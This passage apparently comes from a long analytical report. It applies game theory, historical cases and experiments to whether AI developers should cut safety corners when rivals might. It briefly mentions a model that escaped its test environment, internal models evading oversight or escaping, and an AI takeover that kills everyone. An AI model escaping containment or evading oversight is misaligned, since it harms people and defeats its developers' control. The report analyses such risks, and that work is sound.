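| System card or risk report | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Detailed report required by law | 1.75 | 0.54 |
| Favourable report from outside testers with early access | 3 | 0.67 |

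### Reading the AI Safety Index

Scorecards combine several of these sources. The latest edition of the AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
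| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | D− | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | D− | No |

The risk assessment grade is more useful than the overall grade for predicting whether a rival will finish its tests, because it concerns tests that companies have carried out. The overall grade also counts information sharing, on which eight of the nine companies do better than on risk assessment. The ninth, Meta, gets the same grade for both.

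The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that official reports are true, and that it finds it difficult to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. It can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish this. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one, and its fall from D to F may partly reflect that.

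A developer can use the grades to help set its base rate, but it shouldn't then count the same frameworks and system cards as new evidence, because the experts have already taken them into account. The grades compare companies with a standard of good practice, and nobody has checked how well they predict what a company does when a rival is a month behind. A C+ therefore can't be read as a particular probability that a company will hold back.

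### Selective disclosure and silence

A company can mislead its competitors without publishing anything false, by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a careful company's model has an 80 per cent chance of passing any given safety test, and a careless company's model has a 50 per cent chance. If outsiders choose one test in advance and the model passes, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, which raises the probability that the company is careful from a base rate of 0.40 to 0.52. But suppose the company runs ten such tests and publishes one that the model passed. If the results are independent, even a careless company's model has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing at least one, so the published pass is almost no evidence that the company is careful. A competitor should therefore ask who chose the tests and whether the company has reported all of them.

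In theory, buyers should be able to identify bad companies by their silence, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981. If everyone knows that sellers have information about the quality of their products, and sellers can prove that quality at no cost, the seller with the best product will reveal it. Buyers then think less of the sellers who are still silent, so the best of those has a reason to speak, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from speaking.

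AI companies don't meet these conditions. Outsiders often don't know whether a company has run a particular test, so a silent company may have bad results or none. Even careful companies have good reasons to stay silent, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses helps attackers and an account of its training helps competitors.

The less companies disclose in general, the less a developer can learn from one rival's silence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.40 probability that a rival is careful, and that 20 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones publish a certain kind of report. A report from the rival would double the odds that it is careful, but silence would lower the probability only to 0.37, because most companies of both kinds publish nothing. If a law led 95 per cent of careful companies and 70 per cent of careless ones to publish, silence would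 lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.10.

Silence is most informative when it comes from someone who usually shares information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He was right, and the silence was good evidence because these physicists would have published in peacetime.

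The largest gap in the evidence concerns models that companies use only internally. A developer can delay a release while its own staff use the model to write code and train its successor. A delayed release is therefore good evidence about a rival's release decisions, but weaker evidence about how fast it is moving internally. An internal model could still escape or be stolen, so a rival that is careful about releases may already have caused a disaster. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from evading oversight. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if the company decides it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use.

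### Was Moonshot's cut a costly signal?

An act can be better evidence than a report if it involves a sacrifice a careless company wouldn't have made. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (the files needed to run and modify it) anyone could download once released. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had grown unintentionally during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in two stages of training and removed the material from both. It then tested both versions of the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81 per cent.

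This looks like a costly signal. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of hacking capability, which doubled the share of tasks that its model failed. The cut also put the model behind a competing open model from DeepSeek that it would otherwise have beaten. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's model scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

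However, Moonshot probably gave up little by making the cut. Most customers want a model that writes software, and Moonshot kept the general coding tasks in training. The released model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. After the cut, the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33.3 per cent.

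Even a careless company might have had reasons to curb its model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did. Baptista (2026), *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, notes that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier. The proposal probably came too late to explain a change made during training, but Moonshot may have expected it. Constantin adds that the company had faced scrutiny in August, after its previous model escaped a test environment, and was under pressure from Washington over its chips.

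These explanations matter because they change how likely a careless company would be to make that cut. Suppose a careful company in Moonshot's position would make it with probability 0.6. If the probability for a careless company is 0.1, the ratio is 6, and the probability that Moonshot is careful rises from a base rate of 0.40 to 0.80. If outside pressure raises the careless company's probability to 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the result is 0.50. With a disaster cost of 3, the developer would hold back in the first case and cut corners in the second.

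The lower figure is easier to defend. Outsiders can test the released model once they have its weights, but they can't confirm the size of the cut without the other version, which Moonshot kept. The cut also concerns only one danger, so it is reasonable evidence that Moonshot takes some care over misuse by hackers, but little evidence of whether it tests for loss of control.

Anthropic's six-week delay was probably a bigger sacrifice, since a company can't recover lost weeks. But a delay hurts a leader less than it hurts a company in a close race. Before treating the delay as evidence of Anthropic's values, a competitor should ask how far ahead Anthropic thought it was.

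### Combining several rivals

The developer then has to combine its probabilities for each rival into a single q, the probability that they all hold back. If four rivals each hold back with probability 0.8 and choose independently, q is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. That is high enough for the developer to hold back when the disaster cost is 6, but not when it is 3.

AI companies probably don't choose independently, because they face the same laws, raise money from some of the same investors and read the same news about accidents. Suppose the industry is equally likely to be calm or hurried, and each rival holds back with probability 0.95 when it is calm and 0.65 when it is hurried. Each rival's overall probability is still 0.8, but q, the probability that all four hold back, rises to 0.50, because careless rivals now tend to appear together, which leaves more cases with none. If all four always made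 the same choice, q would be 0.8.

Correlation can also lower q. If one company's restraint tempts another to seize the lead, at least one company will be careless in more cases, and q could fall as low as 0.2. Four estimates of 0.8 are therefore compatible with any q from 0.2 to 0.8, a range that includes both thresholds. A developer that has spent months refining its estimate for each rival may learn more by asking what would make them all hurry at the same time.

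The developer's own mistakes can be correlated too. If it judged all four rivals by their system cards, and system cards turn out to be misleading, it will be wrong about all four.

More evidence is usually most valuable when it concerns the rival whose conduct is most uncertain. Suppose four rivals act independently, and three each have a 0.95 probability of holding back while the fourth has a 0.5 probability. Then q, the probability that all four hold back, is 0.43. Learning that one of the first three is certain to hold back would raise q only to 0.45. Learning the same about the fourth would raise it to 0.86, and learning that the fourth will cut corners would reduce it to zero.

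### Three historical mistakes

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, with serious consequences. Three cases from the twentieth century show which evidence misled people and what finally corrected their mistakes. These cases concern weapons programmes, not safety work. They are also famous partly because the mistakes were large, so they don't show how often such estimates go wrong.

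Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. This was thin evidence of a bomb programme, but the danger of ignoring it was enormous, and the United States launched the Manhattan Project in 1942. Earlier that year the German army had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war and given up its leading role in the research. The Allies did not learn how little Germany had achieved until November 1944, when a scientific mission found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

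The original fear of a German bomb was reasonable, but the project continued after that fear no longer applied. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944 because the project was no longer needed to deter Germany, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. In August 1945 the United States used its bombs on Japan, which had no comparable programme, and killed more than 100,000 people.

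American fears of a missile gap began with a real Soviet success, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He could say this whether or not it was true, and he wanted the Soviet Union to look more dangerous than it was. Satellite photographs corrected the estimate, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers.

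By then, the United States was already expanding its own force, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw much of the expansion, said that year that the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. Besides costing money, the larger American force gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more.

With biological weapons, the mistake was to trust too much. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning them in 1972 and then expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drugs enterprise. The convention did not provide for inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated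 meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some respected scientists outside government found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

For 17 years, Western countries had planned their vaccines and medical defences without knowing what they might face. They avoided the worst consequences because the Soviet Union never used the weapons against them. The mistake also doesn't show that the United States was wrong to give up its own biological weapons in 1969. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little military use for biological ones, so it would have had good reason to give them up even if it had known that the Soviet Union would cheat. Better intelligence would have justified spending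 more on defence, but it wouldn't have given the United States a reason to restart its own programme.

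## Allowing for how rivals react

The developer can change q, the probability that no relevant rival cuts corners, through its actions and its stated expectations. Rivals watch the developer, and a company that sees a competitor hurrying may decide to hurry as well. The rules so far leave this out, because they treat q as a fact about rivals that the developer only has to estimate.

### How a suspicion can come true

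*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how this happens in a stag hunt. Every hunter wants the stag most, but one may still worry that another will chase a rabbit on impulse, or that the other hunter doubts a third. If he says so, the others have more reason to think he is about to leave, so they become more likely to leave themselves. Voicing his suspicion has made it better founded, although nobody's preferences have changed.

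States also face a problem that the hunters don't. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut that country off from its colonies. An AI developer that shortens its tests for fear of being left behind is in a similar position. Its rivals can see that it will release its next model sooner than they expected, but not that it is acting out of fear.

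Jervis also gives an example of how planners can leave out restraint without noticing. A 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A company can make the same mistake if its strategy paper compares racing with being overtaken but leaves out the possibility that every company finishes its tests.

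According to Jervis, most of this comes from the fear of being exploited, so actors who can survive being cheated have an advantage. They can wait to see what the other side does instead of responding to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it had time to stop an aggressor after its intentions became clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, did not have that time. An AI developer that could recover quickly from a lost month has a small g, so it can take the risk of being the first to show restraint.

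### The belief threshold when rivals respond

Let q₀ be the probability that rivals hold back if the developer cuts corners, and q₁ the probability that they hold back if it visibly does so too. With no added risk (d = 0), the expected payoffs are:

- holding back: M − (1 − q₁)(g + c)
- cutting corners: M − c + q₀g

The developer should hold back if q₁(g + c) is greater than g(1 + q₀). If rivals don't react, q₁ and q₀ are equal and the rule reduces to the old one, under which the developer should hold back if q is greater than g/c.

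Suppose c is 3, g is 2, and rivals have a 40 per cent chance of holding back if the developer cuts corners. The developer should hold back if its restraint would raise that chance above 56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under the old rule. The table gives the threshold for q₁ in other cases.

| Disaster cost | q₀ = 0 | q₀ = 0.20 | q₀ = 0.40 | q₀ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.93 | None is enough |
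| c = 3 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| c = 6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that couldn't influence its rival would always cut corners. But if the rival copied whatever the developer did, the developer would get 6 by being careful and 5 by cutting corners, so it would do better to be careful.

This works only if the rival notices the restraint and believes in it in time to respond. Suppose noticing would raise the rival's chance of holding back from 40 to 80 per cent. When c is 3, the developer needs at least a 40 per cent chance that the rival notices, so finishing the tests in private wouldn't be enough.

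A developer's restraint can also make a rival less careful, because the rival may see a chance to take the lead. At a disaster cost of 3, a developer that put q at 70 per cent would normally hold back. But if its restraint lowered that figure, q₁, to 65 per cent, it should cut corners, because holding back requires q₁ to be above 68 per cent. So a developer needs some idea of how each rival would respond before it counts on a good example, since reassurance can work only on a rival that is willing to hold back.

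Added risk favours restraint here too, because it adds (1 − q₀)d to the left-hand side of the rule. If d is 1, the 56 per cent figure falls to 44 per cent.

### Starting with small stakes

A willing developer that wants to raise q₁ has to show that it isn't a committed one, and saying so may not be enough. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that costly signals can reassure the other side if trustworthy players will take larger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

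*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A willing player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. For a committed player the first two payoffs are swapped, so it does best by exploiting the other. Neither player knows the other's type. First-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by a factor that sets how much is at stake.

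These payoffs show why the size of the first step matters. Suppose each player thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the other is willing. In a single round, that is too little trust for anyone to cooperate. With two rounds, there are three cases:

- If the first-round stakes are below 40 per cent of the second-round stakes, a committed player gains by cooperating at first and cheating later, so cooperation proves little.
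- If they are above 67 per cent, a willing player won't take the risk.
- Between the two, willing players cooperate and committed ones don't, so two willing players can recognise each other and cooperate fully in the second round.

Kydd concludes that some suitable level of stakes exists however little the players trust each other. But the range narrows when trust is low, and at 10 per cent trust it runs only from 20 to 25 per cent of the later stakes. Two companies would struggle to choose stakes within that range, since neither knows exactly what a concession is worth to the other. The model also has another equilibrium, in which everybody defects in both rounds, but Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough.

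Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, argue that states should assume the worst about each other, because a cooperative act is either too risky for a well-meaning state or so easy that a hostile one will copy it. Yoder and Haynes reply that this conclusion doesn't follow if states are rational, because a rational state can't ignore a signal that hostile states are less likely to send. They then tested whether real people behave as the model predicts.

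In their laboratory experiment, cooperation between well-meaning players was most successful at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts, but it was much rarer than predicted. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in the model a smaller first step solves that problem. A developer should therefore expect a good signal to raise q₁ by less than a calculation that assumes perfectly rational rivals would suggest.

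A joint statement about safety probably requires too little of an AI company to be a useful first step, while halting work on its main model probably requires too much. Letting outside testers delay a minor release might be about right. If a rival does the same, both can take larger steps. The resulting trust shouldn't be treated as permanent because, as Jervis points out, leaders can't bind their successors. A company that was willing to cooperate last year may now have a new chief executive or more impatient investors.

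### When the race has many rounds

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot game to a race with an unknown number of rounds, so that each side can respond to what the other has done. In every round, both sides choose whether to cut corners. AGI then arrives with probability 1 − p, which ends the race with the payoffs of the one-shot game. With probability p it doesn't arrive, both sides collect some income from their progress so far, and they play again. The interim incomes are:

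- C for each side if both hold back
- D for each side if both cut corners
- F for a side that cuts corners alone
- E for a side that holds back alone

(Capital C and D have nothing to do with the disaster cost c or the added risk d.)

Under a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, both sides hold back until one of them cuts corners, and from then on both cut corners for good. Neither side gains by breaking the arrangement if

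c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D).

The left-hand side is the loss from a breach. After a breach, AGI will arrive by the careless route, a loss of c, and each side loses the difference between C and D in every interim round, of which there are p/(1 − p) on average. The right-hand side is the gain from a breach in the one round before the other side responds. The side that cut corners has the speed gain if AGI arrives in that round, and some extra income if it doesn't. E appears on neither side, but it affects whether the threat is believable, because the injured side must prefer cutting corners to being careful alone.

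Take g = 2, c = 1, C = 1, D = 0.5 and F = 1.5.

| p | Expected rounds until AGI | What a breach costs | What a breach gains | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Holds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Breaks even |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.8 | Fails |

With these values the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, so restraint at p = 0.8 depends entirely on the threat of retaliation. If each side had to choose one course at the start and keep to it, cutting corners against a careful rival would be the better choice at any p, because it would increase both speed and interim income.

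It also depends on C being larger than D, meaning that two careful companies earn more during the race than two careless ones. This may be true if customers punish unreliable products. If hasty releases bring in more money, a long race makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose C is 0.5, D is 1 and c is 3, so that the one-shot game is a stag hunt. Restraint just holds at p = 0.8 but fails at p = 0.9, because a longer race means more rounds of forgone income. Before relying on repetition, a developer should check whether C is larger than D.

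Abraham and colleagues point out that punishment works only if each side can detect a breach. Their condition assumes that detection takes one round. In the example with p = 0.8, a side that can cut corners unnoticed for two rounds gains 2.16, and for three rounds 2.93, still just under the 3.0 it stands to lose. With four rounds the gain is 3.54, so restraint fails. If a round is a quarter, restraint holds when a breach goes unnoticed for nine months, but not for a year.

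### Near the finish, and after a mistake

Reciprocity gets weaker as AGI approaches. The simplest case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both sides cut corners in it. Because they will do so whatever happens earlier, the threat of retaliation has no force in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An unknown finishing date prevents this, but only while the finish seems far enough away.

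Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed but note that it could change as knowledge accumulates. If p is 0.8 now and both sides expect it to be 0.2 in two years, they should expect restraint to fail by then, so they have less to lose by breaking it now. As p approaches zero, the condition becomes c > g, the requirement for a stag hunt in the one-shot game. A developer can therefore hope that reciprocity will sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma during the early rounds, but near the end only a large enough disaster cost will keep both sides careful.

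A company can misread its rival at any stage. A routine release can look rushed from outside, and a false rumour can look like a leak. Under grim trigger, a single misreading ends restraint for good. If there is a 5 per cent chance of one in each round, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one in ten rounds. Copying the rival's last move is less drastic, but if one company misreads the other and cuts corners, the two can go on retaliating against each other long after the original mistake.

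A milder threat can be enough to deter cheating. In the example with p = 0.8, a company gains 0.6 from a single breach compared with continued restraint. If both sides then cut corners for one round before returning to restraint, the company loses 0.48, which is less than it gained. If they do so for two rounds, it loses 0.86, so the breach isn't worthwhile. When a mistake triggers the retaliation, each side loses 1.08 over two rounds, about a third of the 3.0 it would lose if retaliation never ended.

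The developer could also wait for a second sign before retaliating, as Jervis's more secure states can. If the rival really is cutting corners, the developer loses (1 − p)g by waiting one round, leaving interim income aside. That loss is 0.4 when p is 0.8 and 1.6 when p is 0.2, so the developer loses much less by waiting early in the race than late in it.

### What people did in an experimental race

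These models assume that players respond to each other. A July 2026 experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people do. Pairs of players acted as rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. They could see each other's previous choices and progress. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

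In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 units each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, or the two split it if they were level.

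Players who had made unsafe choices and then won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe. For a player who was unsafe in every round, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90 per cent cap than with a 60 per cent one, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time under both the 60 and 90 per cent caps, and 64 per cent of the time under a 10 per cent cap.

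The opponent's last move did predict an unsafe choice. In the simpler version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the log-odds of an unsafe reply by 0.86, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. A player with an even chance of being unsafe after a safe move would have a 70 per cent chance after an unsafe one. In the fuller versions, the effect was about 0.6, which would make that chance 65 per cent. The effect was statistically strong in every version.

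The evidence that people take more risk when they are behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third with each step a player was behind in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to make an unsafe choice. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that neither shows what caused a player's next move.

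### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put language models into the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. The share was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

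The seven models also responded to different things. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, that move predicted almost nothing, and the gap between the players mattered most. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the size of the risk. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 54 per cent of the time, close to the human average, but no single factor predicted its choices well. Two players can therefore have nearly the same average but very different values of q₁ and q₀.

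Describing a company's executive in the instructions as highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly averse to it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own risk tolerance, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played.

Pham and colleagues also tested how well a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may well do better, but the result still shows that sensible-looking moves aren't proof that a model is following the race.

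A developer can have a language model play its rivals in a planning exercise, which can turn up reactions that planners hadn't thought of. But the exercise can't supply q₁, because the result would depend heavily on which model the developer chose and how it described the rival's executives.

### From the games to companies

The human experiment is better evidence, but its conditions were very different from those an AI company faces. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds for about 20 minutes, and they saw every move immediately, while a real rival's shortcuts may stay hidden for months. Each setback affected only one player, so nobody had to worry about a disaster caused by someone else. Being unsafe paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, and people may have copied unsafe moves simply to avoid losing the prize.

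Even so, the copying gives a developer some reason to think that q₁ is higher than q₀, though it doesn't show how much higher. It is consistent with many older experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often reciprocate.

In the running example, if a rival company copied as strongly as these players did in the simpler analysis, q₁ might be 0.50 and q₀ 0.30. At a disaster cost of 3, q₁ would need to be above 0.52 to justify holding back, so the developer should still cut corners, though only just. At a cost of 6, q₁ would need to be above only 0.325, so the developer should hold back. A developer that ignored the rival's reaction and used 0.30 for q would cut corners in both cases.

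### Should the laggard pause first?

The essay *pause from behind losing heroically* argues that the laggard in an AI race should pause first, whereas most proposals for a slowdown start with the leader because it has time to spare. In the essay's scenario, two competitors are racing to superintelligence. The winner either controls the world or loses control of the AI, which then kills everyone. Pausing before the finish makes the second outcome less likely, so a laggard that is certain to lose is better off losing to a leader that has paused. If the laggard pauses and proves that it has, the leader can safely pause too.

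For the laggard, the argument has four conditions:

- It can't catch up if both sides continue at their present speeds.
- The leader won't slow down enough for the laggard to overtake it.
- The laggard would prefer the leader's victory to an AI takeover.
- Coming second brings no reward that would make it worth continuing.

The leader must be able to tell if the laggard starts again. It must also be confident that the laggard couldn't then catch up, whether with today's methods or through a breakthrough made during the pause.

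If the laggard gives up nothing by stopping, then any chance that the leader will pause in response makes stopping worthwhile, even if the laggard doesn't expect it to. This reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the laggard gives up nothing.

Even a small chance of winning can make it better for the laggard to keep racing than to pause. Suppose, as in the running example, that winning is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and a disaster is worth −30. If the laggard's pause has a 30 per cent chance of persuading the leader to pause, and the leader's pause would cut the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points, the laggard gains 0.3 × 0.05 × 30 = 0.45 by pausing. By continuing, it gains its chance of overtaking multiplied by 8, the difference between winning and coming second. It should therefore keep racing if that chance is above about 6 per cent. In the model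 by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that would have a 12 per cent chance of winning if both sides paused often prefers to keep racing.

The fourth condition is even harder for a company to meet. A developer in second or fifth place can still sell its models, and investors may fund it for that reason alone. In the example, if continuing brought in just 0.5 more than pausing, the laggard would continue even with no chance of winning. The essay acknowledges that the argument fails if a second-rate superintelligence would still be very useful to its owner.

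The two sides' conditions also conflict somewhat. A leader with a secure lead of six months can pause for nearly six months without anyone's help. The laggard's pause matters only if the leader wants to pause for longer or doesn't trust its estimate of the lead. But a leader that is unsure of its lead will also worry about a breakthrough during the pause.

The laggard then has to convince the leader. In Kydd's theory, a signal works because an untrustworthy player would lose too much by sending it, but a company with no hope of winning loses little by stopping. A company that planned to resume in secret could make the same announcement. The leader would be convinced by something it can check, such as inspections, or something that would take the laggard a long time to undo, such as giving up its chips. If there were several laggards, all of them would have to do this.

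The essay's author recommended the strategy only when the laggard's position was already hopeless. Trying to put rivals in that position, for instance by racing harder, would make the world more dangerous if they didn't give up. In May 2026 the author mostly withdrew the argument, saying that AI progress might not be smooth enough for it to work and that a short pause would probably not solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

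A more modest version holds despite these objections. A company far behind the leader usually gains little by skipping safety tests, because skipping them hardly changes who wins. With a speed gain of 0.4 instead of 2 and a disaster cost of 3, its belief threshold is 13 per cent, before counting any effect on the leader. Such a company can finish its tests, keep selling its models and let the leader see that it isn't rushing to catch up.

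## Testing the race models behind the answer

Most of the calculations so far rest on Abraham and colleagues' table, in which two players choose between two actions. Other models of AI races have different rules for who wins, what causes a disaster and how the players choose. A developer can put more trust in a choice if these models also favour it. If a model favours the opposite choice, the developer needs to know which assumption causes the difference and whether that assumption holds in its own race.

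### Skill, safety and who finishes first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' levels, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

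A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to μ, and skill matters more when μ is larger. Skipping all safety work adds only 1 to a team's score in the race, which rarely changes the winner if μ is 10 but often does if μ is 1.5.

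The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capability.

In the **no-information** case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But the change also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

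With private information, each team knows only its own capability. Its safety level is that capability divided by (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks.

**Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability, and the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, again capped at 1. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team doesn't try to catch up, because it would have to cut its safety to zero to draw level, and a win with no safety is a certain disaster.

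The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0% | 23% | 16% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes the race more dangerous. In the top row, the risk doubles when the teams learn their own capabilities. Publishing everyone's capabilities adds little risk there but a lot when μ is 4. With private information, the winner is careless only if every team is weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. With public information, it is enough for the top two teams to be close.

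The bottom row is closer to the running example. If winning is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a disaster subtracts a further 30, a rival's success is about a quarter as bad as a disaster. At that level of enmity, public information is safer than private information. The warning against openness about capability therefore depends partly on how much the teams mind losing.

A developer also can't gain by choosing to stay ignorant on its own. In the top row, each team expects a payoff of 0.375 when neither has any information. A team that secretly learned its own capability could raise its payoff to about 0.41 if its rival kept its old level of safety. Each team therefore has a reason to learn more, even though both are worse off when both know more.

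### The cost of a wrong belief

With e at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 but thinks its lead is 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6. It would win at either level, but the lower one raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent. The American fear of a German bomb was a mistake of this kind.

A leader that makes the opposite mistake, overestimating its lead, can lose the race. Suppose it is ahead by 0.2, thinks it is ahead by 0.6, and chooses a safety level of 0.6. A rival that notices can win with a safety level just under 0.4. The chance of disaster is then about 60 per cent, lower than the 80 per cent that a well-informed leader would have accepted, but the leader has lost to a team whose success it values at nothing. A company will worry more about overestimating its lead, even though underestimating it is worse for everybody else.

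All three versions of the model assume that teams know the payoffs. In the "no information" version, teams lack information only about capability. They still know e, know that their rivals share it, and know how safety affects the risk. None of the versions covers the harder problem of a developer that doesn't know what its rivals want.

That knowledge matters a great deal in the public case, because the e that sets the leader's safety is the second team's enmity. The leader has to be just fast enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile for the second team. With a lead of 0.3, it can choose a safety of 0.6 if the second team's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if that enmity is 1. A leader that assumes the worst about a moderate rival therefore runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster when a 40 per cent risk would have kept it in front. This agrees with the earlier finding about maximin, although the model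 is quite different.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

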